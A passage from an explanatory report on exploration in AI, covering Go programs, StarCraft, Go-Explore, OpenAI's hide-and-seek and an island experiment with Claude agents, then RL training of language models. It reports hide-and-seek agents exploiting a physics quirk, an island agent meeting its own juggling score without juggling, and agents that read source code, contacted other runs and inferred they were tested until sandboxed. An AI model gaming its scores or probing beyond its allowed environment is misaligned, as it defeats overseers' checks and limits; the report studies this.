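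The program stayed closer to human play than its results might suggest. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences before coming to prefer some new ones, and the larger network matched professionals' moves in 51.3% of positions, slightly more often than the smaller one. The program differed more from humans in the order in which it learned. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early, late in its training. Anyone who judged the half-trained program by human standards would have seen that it grasped harder ideas and wrongly assumed that it could read a ladder.

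The finished AlphaGo Zero still depended on search for much of its strength, because its network had learned only part of what search could find. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. A gap of 200 points on this scale means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games.

### What people learned from the programs

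Professionals soon began to borrow the programs' ideas. DeepMind (2017) described an AlphaGo corner sequence that most players would have ruled out because it gives the opponent a powerful wall. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, played it in a tournament and won.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choices. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Previously unrecorded moves also became more frequent, and became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to break with tradition and explore, but they word this cautiously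 because other things also changed in those years.

A natural experiment with Go players in the Korean Army gives better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports that these players had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. In another study the review cites, the quality of decisions rose by more than half a percentage point in the year after a free program came out in 2017, and the gain levelled off at about two points within two years. Younger players gained considerably more.

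It is harder to tell how much of this was exploration by people and how much was copying, because a move that is new to the human record can be routine for a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence that human moves have agreed much more often with those of a program like AlphaGo Zero since 2017, as copying would produce. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed more than 118,000 games played since 1600 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. Both findings could hold if players kept most of the old openings but played differently later in the game.

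Recent human games contain moves that people learned from self-play programs, so a network trained now to imitate human games could pick up some of what those programs discovered through exploration. This makes the comparison between imitation and self-play less clear than it was in AlphaGo Zero.

### Games where exploration needed help

Self-play can start from random moves in Go partly because every game ends in a result, even when both sides play badly, and that result tends to favour the side that played slightly better. Starting from random actions is harder in StarCraft II because they almost never produce a strategy. A player has to gather resources, construct buildings and command an army through thousands of actions, with much of the map hidden.

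DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games of StarCraft II (Vinyals et al., 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). This alone made it better than about 84% of active players. AlphaStar then trained in a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked players.

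AlphaStar's training used human games throughout. A KL penalty discouraged the agent from departing too far from the imitation policy, and the agent earned extra reward for following openings sampled from human games. The KL penalty in the ten-step lock example ruled out the discovery, but AlphaStar's penalty kept it trying a range of workable strategies when it might otherwise have settled on one through self-play and forgotten the rest. The penalty helped here because human StarCraft players already use most of the strategies that win.

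In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, and most reinforcement learners never got that far. Novelty bonuses helped, but they wear off, so an agent that finds two promising corridors and explores one may have no bonus left to draw it back to the other. Even when it tries to go back, the random actions it takes to explore may kill it on the way.

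Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, separated the journey back from the exploring. Their program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping together those whose screens look alike, along with the way it got to each. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Choose a situation from the archive, favouring those that seem promising or little explored.
2. Return to it without exploring, by restoring a saved copy of the game.
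3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, and keep the better route when two lead to the same place.

The routes this finds work only if the game unfolds exactly as before. A second phase therefore uses the program's own best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with random variation. Without any game-specific knowledge, this policy averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

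Go-Explore's random actions are as crude as epsilon-greedy's, but it can return to a saved point in the game and explore from there, so it never has to repeat the hard part of the journey by luck. This requires a game that can be saved and restored. In later work, the same team trained a policy to travel back to a chosen situation, which removes the need for saved games but means that something can go wrong on the way.

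### Strategies the designers had not foreseen

In both of those games, the researchers knew roughly what good play would look like. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, describes a game of hide-and-seek in which simulated agents did several things the researchers had not expected. Two teams shared a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps, and agents could lock objects in place. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move, and neither team was directly rewarded for using the objects.

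Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to push a ramp against the barricade and climb over. The hiders then used their preparation time to lock the ramps out of reach. Each side's success changed the problem for the other, so both had reason to keep exploring even without a bonus for novelty.

The seekers responded to the locked ramps by exploiting a quirk of the simulation. An agent that stood on a box and held it could still propel itself, and the box moved with it. Seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before they hid. Baker and colleagues had not known that the simulation allowed some of these strategies. In other versions of the game, hiders pushed ramps out through the outer walls, where seekers couldn't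 use them, and seekers launched themselves into the air using a ramp at a suitable angle to a wall.

The barricades and the box-riding came from the same training process and earned the same reward. People admire the barricades and call the box-riding an exploit because they had an idea of how the game should be played, which the reward did not include. A team that wants strategies like the barricades therefore cannot encourage more exploration and assume that no exploits will appear. Researchers can close a loophole once they have seen it, but in this experiment the agents found the loopholes first.

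### Thirty hours on an island without a task

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with no score would do nothing or repeat itself. The experiment, run at MIT, gave a body on a simulated island to Claude Code, a coding assistant running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. The assistant received the position of every object as text, and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. The island had platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The designers also included a hidden rule that a hard enough impact from the rock created new cubes.

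Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours alone on the island. Each agent received the opening message "Begin" and, whenever it stopped, an automatic reply telling it to carry on with whatever it wanted to do. Every hour, the software restored the island to its original state and cleared the agent's session. The agent kept only its own files, mainly a log of events and notes on facts and techniques. The model's weights did not change, so an agent could carry what it learned into the next hour only through those files.

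The agents built towers, climbed, bowled the rock at cubes and laid out constellations on the ground. Although they had the same model, instructions and starting state, their histories differed so widely that one agent's behavior would have been a poor guide to another's. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in hour 2 and another only in hour 30. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time drawing with the cubes, making a new figure nearly every hour.

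To measure learning, Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four goals, with a fresh island and one hour for each goal. They compared the results with those of 13 agents whose notes were blank.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
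| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The experienced agents were clearly better at three of the goals. No group spent 30 hours practising assigned tasks, so the comparison measures the value of 30 hours on the island, not whether undirected exploration is better or worse than practice. One fresh agent discovered the rock trick during its hour of tower-building. It had built two towers and recorded them as the maximum possible with twelve cubes. After receiving the automatic reply to continue, it moved the rock, noticed an extra cube, tested the effect with more throws and finished with at least five towers.

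To test the role of the notes, Cloos and colleagues removed every mention of the rock trick from agent 2's files and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal. The number of towers fell from six to two, the most that twelve cubes allow, and the other three scores did not change. This is strong evidence that the skill depended on the notes. But it comes from three agents that the researchers selected, and the five runs all tested the same notes, so it can't show how often notes matter this much.

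The researchers also deleted from agent 1's notes a technique that the designers had not known about. A block thrown straight up from the ground, even at full speed, does not reach the top of the Spire. Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump also gains the speed of the jump and goes much higher. Agent 9 tested this explanation by throwing a block while falling, and the throw was lower, as expected. After the deletion, agent 1 needed 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But the deletion improved its score for getting objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

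The technique was possible because OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, which had written the code for the island, added the rule about speed without being asked. So the agents found something that was new to the designers but came from another program. As software writes more of the worlds in which agents train, designers may know less about what agents can do in them.

### When the notes were wrong

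Exploring the island also made some agents worse at building towers. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any fresh agent's. Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had a note that placing blocks was unreliable for stacking and that it should throw them into position instead. Deleting the note made its tallest tower significantly taller.

Agent 12 wrote in its notes that jumping gave a tiny lift and was "useless for climbing real obstacles". It labeled this "verified" and added advice not to waste time trying. The other twelve agents recorded a way to climb by combining a jump with a move. An agent that uses the optimistic rule would eventually retry an action after one unlucky trial, because the action's bonus grows while it goes unused. Agent 12's notes instead discouraged it from retrying, because it began each new session by reading the advice not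 to.

A wrong measurement could spread in the same way. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported ten perfect cycles. The agent recorded the result and built a monument to it. Later it tried 50 cycles, and the program reported completing them all in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. Agent 10 spotted the contradiction, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria. It had created its own score and met it without juggling, even though nobody had given it a reward to hack.

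### How much the prompt mattered

The agents in the main experiment had some direction, because an instruction file described each one as a naturally curious agent that got bored easily and loved exploring. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more Claude agents without that file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. These agents still had some encouragement to experiment, because their note-taking templates included instructions to record techniques and separate tested facts from hypotheses. The comparison also covered only what the agents did, not how much they learned.

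Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the full instructions to be curious, but they took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. The Claude agents seem not to have needed the request for curiosity, which was not enough to make the others explore as widely. Much of the tendency to explore must have come from the models or from the assistant software around them, which also differed.

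Cloos and colleagues had to limit where the agents explored. In early trials, some agents read the source code that defined the island, and some found other runs in progress and interacted with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then removed these options by putting each agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it could see only its own files and had no network connection except to the island. They report that this dealt with the problem.

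### Where games stop being a guide

Games have fixed rules, and AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go. It could therefore search through the consequences of a move before playing it, which few agents outside a game can do. The score was also exact, and it measured what the designers cared about. The score in hide-and-seek was equally exact, but agents still learned to ride on boxes. An exact score therefore doesn't prevent unintended behavior when the rules permit something the designers never considered.

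In most of these contests, the agent also has no partner who needs to predict its moves. AlphaGo benefited when move 37 surprised its opponent, but in games that require cooperation, such as Diplomacy and Overcooked, surprising a partner can ruin a plan.

Failure in a game wastes only computing time. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of terrible moves while learning to play good ones, but its wins don't show how many mistakes would be tolerable on a road or in a factory, where Cloos and colleagues think an agent should not improvise. In hour 5 on a simulated island, agent 9 threw the only ring too hard and lost it in the sea. It built a heart out of blocks as a memorial, and the next reset restored the ring.

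## Experiments in language models: new solutions or better odds on old ones

A base model is an imitator, so on a mathematics problem it produces the kinds of answers people produce, good and bad. Developers often then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They agree that the trained model usually solves many more problems on its first try, but disagree about whether it has found solutions that were out of its reach before or just gives the right ones more often. Action C in the four-action example was ambiguous in the same way, because the imitator already took it once in a thousand steps.

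### Learning from a group of answers

The most common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does the following for each problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. Training raises the probability of the answers above the average and lowers the probability of the rest.

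The size of each push is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets a push of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each of them gets only +0.38. A rare success therefore gets a strong push, provided that it turns up in the group at all.

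If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most on the problems the model most needs to learn. (Eight correct answers also give no push, but the model has little left to learn from those problems.) Their claim covers only the part of the update that comes from the reward. A KL penalty can still change the model, and what the model learns from other problems may carry over.

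If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. The chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The two can be very far apart:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that a group of 8 teaches something | Pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | about 100% |
| 10% | 57% | about 100% |
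| 1% | 7.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10% |

If a model answers a problem correctly 0.1% of the time, a researcher who samples 1,000 answers will probably find a correct one and conclude that the model can solve the problem. Training that samples answers in groups of eight gets a correct one to learn from in about one group in 125. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems can lower the rare solution's probability as well as raise it.

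### The case that training only improves the odds

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave the same problems many times to base models and to versions of those models after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The problems came from six collections, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME, an American mathematics competition.

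The trained models did better on one try, but the base models overtook them on all six collections as the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds. On one of these collections, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues also tested two trained models known for their strong AIME results. These started nearly 30 points ahead, but the base model still overtook them with more tries. The researchers report the same pattern for programming and for problems that include pictures, although the starting models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions.

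Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one of them 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The average score on a single try rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model averages over 99% and the trained model only 61%, because the trained model usually fails to solve the second problem even in 256 tries. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain the crossing curves this way, though they take the other side in the dispute.

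Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base models were to write the trained models' reasoning, and found that they could plausibly have written it already. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve, whereas reinforcement learning concentrated the model on solutions it already had. This result is the reverse of what one would expect from Go. Part of the reason must be that AlphaGo Zero's search tried moves its network would rarely have chosen, while a language model in a GRPO run has no such search and can learn only from answers it happens to write.

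Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, measured how training changed a model's weights and broke up the change into simple patterns. In one experiment, they kept only the largest pattern every ten training steps and discarded the rest. The model earned less reward in training but did nearly as well on new problems. They take this as support for the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes sampling more efficient. The evidence is indirect, because a simple change to the weights need not have a simple effect on what the model can do. The discarded patterns also affected safety. When the researchers kept only the largest pattern in one finished model's weight change, its score on a safety benchmark fell from 77.4 to 73.2.

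### Counting problems gained and lost

An average score can hide changes on individual questions, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. They counted a question as solved if at least one of a model's answers was correct, and their main comparisons used between 1,024 and 16,384 tries per question. "Gained" questions are those only the trained model solved, and "lost" questions are those only its starting model solved.

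| Trained model (size in billions of parameters) | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron (7) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork (7) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron (14) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 (14) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more solvable questions than it gained, but the typical question stayed solvable and became much easier. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, for example, ProRL got 96% of questions right on the first try, compared with 12% for its starting model, and both got all of them right within 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL got 28% right on the first try and its starting model got 4%, but with 1,024 tries ProRL got 30% and the starting model got 40%.

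The raw counts exaggerate the imbalance between losses and gains, because a model can lose only questions its starting model could solve, and the starting models solved most of them. ProRL v2 lost 175 of the 2,563 questions its starting model had solved (6.8%) and gained 48 of the 841 it had not (5.7%). On the mathematics questions alone, it gained a larger share (9 of 136, or 6.6%) than it lost (62 of 1,411, or 4.4%). The questions the starting model had not solved were also presumably the hardest in the set, since they were still unsolved after thousands of tries.

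Chance also moves some questions from one column to another. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 tries on average, about a third of all runs of 1,000 tries will have no success, so two runs of the same model would disagree about some questions. Chance could easily explain Phi-4's 23 losses against 16 gains, but not 175 losses against 48 gains. The evidence for real losses is therefore good in the smaller models and weak in the largest.

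The 14-billion-parameter models lost the least, but their starting points and training recipes also differed, so size may not be the reason. Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake their trained versions at 32 billion parameters, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to small models. Even 32 billion is small next to the largest models in use, and researchers have tested most methods for widening the search only at 3 to 8 billion.

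Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, by imitation of worked solutions and by reinforcement learning, and gave each version 256 tries per question. The model trained by imitation solved at least as many questions as the starting model on all six tests. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer than the starting model on four tests and more on the two AIME tests. On Minerva, it solved more questions than the imitation-trained model with a single try (41% to 36%) but fewer with 256 tries (55% to 67%). The narrowing therefore came from the training method, because imitation produced a wider range of correct answers with the same starting model and problems.

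### Whether longer training finds more

ProRL, which supplies two rows of the table above, is the best-known attempt to show that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it runs for long enough. It started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and used several methods to keep the model exploring. One unusual method was to reset the KL penalty's reference policy from time to time, so that the model could move far from its starting point in stages.

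The 2025 ProRL paper claims in its title that prolonged training expands what a model can reason about. *The Invisible Leash*, a later paper with four of the same authors, supports a weaker claim. On three kinds of puzzle, including working out the rule that turns one row of numbers into another and colouring a network of 20 points, ProRL v1 kept its lead over the starting model even at the largest number of tries. On nine other kinds, the starting model caught up completely, and on three it overtook ProRL. These were mostly tasks that ProRL's designers had picked out as hard for the starting model, so they are where one would most expect to find new solutions. Long training seems to have produced some new solutions to puzzles. In ordinary mathematics, where the starting model had already seen a great deal, new solutions made up less than 1% of ProRL v2's successes.

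### Long solutions from reliable steps

Wang and colleagues used problems that no model could have memorised. Their software generates small algebraic systems. In one, letters stand for base-7 digits, and each number is a move forwards or backwards. FWD(ad) means three steps forwards and BACK(ef) means 33 steps backwards, so together they make BACK(ec), or 30 steps backwards. The other systems imitate a cipher machine, a knitting pattern and a Rubik's cube.

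Wang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single operations, with 3,200 examples from each system. They then tested the models on 800 chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 tries, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average success rate within that 22.6% was about 60%.

As with the ten-step lock, the explanation is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a chain of five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, it completes the chain 17% of the time, which is about 70 times as often. The measurements fit this account fairly well. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps correlated with its success on the whole chain, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

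The experiment also shows how training can get around the missing signal. The models answered enough single-step problems correctly to learn from them, without needing a lucky success on a chain. But this method requires someone to know what the steps are and supply problems that exercise them one at a time. Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single steps they had already mastered, because the training maximises the average reward, which can rise even when one skill declines if another improves more. The Qwen models mostly avoided this.

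### A curriculum with some borrowed solutions

The largest reported gain at high numbers of tries belongs to the June 2026 study by Cai and colleagues. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Each round went as follows:

1. The model tried every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sorted the problems by how many tries it took to get the first correct answer.
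2. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to a few problems that the model had barely solved or just failed to solve, and the model learned to imitate them.
3. The model trained with GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that most groups would contain no correct answer.

On average, training with the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO training lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved between them. After training with the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but could no longer solve 38 that the base models had solved. That ratio of gains to losses is much better than any in Wu and colleagues' table.

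It is hard to judge how much the teacher contributed. Each model saw only 60 to 103 worked solutions over the three rounds, which is very few for imitation learning. But these solutions were for the problems that the model couldn't learn from alone, and the experiment included no version of the curriculum without them. The gain could come from the choice of problems, from the borrowed solutions, or from both, so it isn't evidence that a model can surpass its base model through its own exploration.

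The paper's tables give two different pass@256 scores for one of the Qwen models on AIME 2025 after the curriculum, 63.3% in one and 53.3% in another. The lower score would mean no gain. Several starting scores also look low. One model that had already been trained on a strong reasoner's solutions solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first try. If the base models were running out of space or putting their answers in the wrong form, some of the improvement may have come from finishing answers properly rather than finding them.

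The effect of ordinary GRPO also varied widely between models, which the average does not show. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, GRPO alone raised pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. For Llama on a broader set of mathematics problems, it lowered pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. This kind of training can therefore widen the range of problems that some models can solve and narrow it for others.

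### What a success in a thousand tries is worth

Much of this evidence rests on pass@k at very large k, which has a weakness in mathematics because the program checks only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries and a more than 99.9% chance within 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's starting model reached 93.3% on AIME 2024 at 8,192 tries, compared with 83.3% for ProRL v1. The gap is three problems out of 30, at a number of tries where random guessing would solve nearly all of them.

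The base model also tends to benefit more from lucky guesses. A model that gives many different answers is more likely to reach the correct number by chance than one that repeats the same wrong answer, and Wu and colleagues found that training often makes the final answers less varied.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the models' reasoning themselves. They checked the school-arithmetic questions that each model got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. There were 25 such questions for each model. The base model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME questions, the base model had sound reasoning for 5 of the 6 clear cases, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models' rare successes therefore mostly came from sound reasoning, though the AIME samples are too small to show which model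 had more such successes. The programming results are less open to doubt, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

A language model, like the imitator in the four-action example, never gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, even if the answer is the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. Training therefore cannot add to the model's support in the strict sense, which is the set of answers with nonzero probability. When researchers call a solution new, they have to mean that it was too rare to see before, and what counts as too rare depends on how many answers they sampled. If a model fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 16,384 straight failures, the upper limit is about 0.02%.

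The number of tries accounts for a good part of the disagreement. A model that completes the chain of five steps 0.24% of the time would fail all 128 tries about 73% of the time, and Wang and colleagues would then class the problem as beyond the model. With 1,000 tries, it would succeed at least once about 91% of the time, and Yue and colleagues would then say the base model could already solve the problem. If training then raised the rate to 17%, Wang and colleagues would report a new ability, while Yue and colleagues would report better odds.

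The difference matters more in longer chains. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would complete a chain of 20 steps about once in 30 billion tries. At 90% per step, it would do so about 12% of the time. In practice, the trained model can find a solution that nobody could have found by sampling the base model. That solution is new as a combination of steps the base model could already take separately. None of these experiments shows a model inventing a step it couldn't already take, and experiments that only require combining known steps can't establish whether a model could invent one.

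The distinction also helps developers predict what training might bring out. If training only raises the odds of things that a base model does once in a thousand tries, developers can see most of them beforehand by looking through a few thousand samples. This check would fail for long combinations, because the base model would almost never produce the whole sequence.

### Why the search narrows

Training tends to narrow a model's range because every correct answer earns the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method 30% of the time and by an unusual one 1% of the time. In a group of eight answers, the standard method appears 2.4 times on average and the unusual one 0.08 times, so training reinforces the standard method 30 times as often. Because the probabilities must add up to one, making the standard method more likely tends to make the unusual one less likely, even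 though both are correct. The unusual method might be the only one that works on a different problem.

Researchers follow this with *entropy*, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

A policy that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of 1.39. The agent from the first example that takes A 97% of the time and the other three 1% each has an entropy of 0.17. In many training runs the entropy of the model's word choices drops steeply near the start, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, observed it within the first 50 steps of ordinary GRPO training on models that handle pictures and text, and progress then stalled. They also cite a formula that others had fitted to such runs,

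$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is performance and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the run. According to the formula, a model buys performance by using up entropy, and when none is left, performance stops at $b-a$.

The obvious remedy is to slow the fall in entropy. Some methods add an entropy term to the training objective, and others add randomness only at words where the answer could go in different directions. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, loosens a limit on updates. GRPO stops encouraging a word once an update has raised its probability by 20%, so a word at 50% can reach 60%, but a word at 1% can reach only 1.2%. DAPO raises this limit to 28% and keeps the limit on decreases unchanged, so the probabilities of unlikely words can rise a little faster. With all these methods, the model still learns only from its own answers.

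DAPO improves scores on a single try, but it doesn't seem to prevent the narrowing. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, including DAPO, and found only small differences in how close each came to the base model's pass@256. In a comparison that used DAPO for reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues found that the number of solvable questions shrank on four of six tests.

Entropy may also be the wrong thing to preserve. In some of the models that Wu and colleagues studied, training made the choice of words more varied but the final answers less varied. Such a model can phrase each line of a calculation in many ways and still reach the same result every time, so measuring only the entropy of its words would wrongly suggest that it was exploring more.

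### Exploring in the model's internal states

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's loss of variety begins in its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes and uses to choose each word. They suggest that as a model loses its flexibility, these states come to follow the same few patterns whatever the problem.

ReLaX measures how varied the changes in a model's hidden states are. It transforms the states so that a single linear rule can roughly predict each one from the one before. The rule breaks down into separate patterns, some of which die away quickly while others persist. The measure is the variance of the sizes of the rule's eigenvalues, which is higher when the patterns behave more differently from one another. ReLaX gives a bonus for a high value, but only on answers that scored above their group's average, so that it doesn't reward variety in wrong answers. When the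 value gets too high, a KL penalty pulls the model back.

On six sets of mathematics problems, ReLaX beat the best earlier method by an average of 4.3 points with one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.3 points with another. Its guidance comes entirely from each model's own trials. The scores measure average accuracy, so the gains show that the models became more reliable, which reweighting alone could achieve. The scores don't measure whether the models can now solve problems that their base models would miss in hundreds of tries.

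### Help that the trainers later take away

Trainers can make a correct answer more likely instead of making a model's answers more varied. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved examples before some of the training problems. Half of the problems came with examples at the start of training, and that share fell steadily to zero, so by the end the model had to solve the problems without examples.

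Word sorting, where the model alphabetizes a list of made-up words, shows why this helps. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 1.3% of the time, or 8.7% with examples in the prompt. If all the lists were equally hard, a group of eight answers would contain a success about 10% of the time without examples and 52% of the time with them. The model would still usually fail with examples, but training would have a correct answer to reinforce about five times as often. After training with examples, the model sorted 76% of the lists correctly without them, compared with 53% after ordinary GRPO.

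Agashe and colleagues found gains in all ten combinations of two models and five puzzles, though some were only one or two points. The most striking result was in Q, a terse programming language that appears in little public code. After ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote valid Q 89% of the time, but its programs passed all the tests only 5% of the time. With the examples, it wrote valid code 81% of the time, and its programs passed all the tests 26% of the time.

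The method can also hurt performance. Under a different training algorithm, it raised the score on one puzzle from 23% to 66% but lowered the score on another from 8.7% to 1.7%. The researchers think the examples have to suit the task. The guidance comes from outside the model being trained, since a stronger model, GPT-5.2, wrote the reasoning for the puzzle examples, and the researchers had already verified the programs used as Q examples.

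In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), one copy of the base model goes through a complete run of reinforcement learning and then guides the training of a fresh copy. When the new model confidently picks a word to which the guide assigns a low probability, the guide's choice replaces it. This happens in only one of every 16 answers in a group, and that answer counts only if it is correct. The guidance stops after 60 training steps. With two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training was faster than with DAPO and reached higher accuracy on AIME 2024.

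This approach uses no outside solutions, but it requires an extra training run. It seems to speed up the search more than widen it. The guide intervenes exactly where the new model departs from what the first run learned to prefer, so if the first run had dropped a rare but useful method, the guide would steer the second run away from it too.

### Working back from the answer

In ordinary training, the program that scores a model's answers has the correct answer, but the model never sees it. In *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (October 2026), Shi, Chen and colleagues show the correct answer to a second copy of the model and ask it to reason its way there. They keep the attempts that succeed. The copy then reads this reasoning and goes through an ordinary attempt by the model, giving its own probabilities for each next word. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model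 gets feedback on every word instead of one score at the end.

The main benefit for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, was faster training. After one hour, it scored 55% on biology questions, compared with 31% for GRPO. After ten hours, the two were within a point of each other. In chemistry, the final scores were 83% and 74% for GRPO, while in physics, materials science and software tool use, the final gains over GRPO were between 0.6 and 2.3 points. These are the best test scores each method reached within the time limit, which inflates the results for all of them. They are also averages over 16 answers, so they too don't measure pass@k at large k.

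Shi and colleagues also tried giving the copy reasoning from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. After ten hours, the copy did worse on all five subjects than it did with reasoning the model had worked out for itself. They think a model learns more easily from reasoning that is close to what it would have written itself. If so, the solutions that would most extend what a model can do may also be the hardest for it to learn.

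The method has the same weakness as pass@k, because reasoning that ends at the right answer can still be wrong, and a model that already knows the answer can easily reach it by a bad argument. It also works only when someone already has the answer. For a theorem that nobody has proved, there is nothing to show the copy, so the model again depends on a correct attempt turning up in its group.

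## Experiments on predictability: agents that act with or for people

People who ask for a predictable agent can mean *anticipation*, where an observer can guess the agent's next action, or a *known range*, where the agent's behaviour stays within limits that people know in advance.

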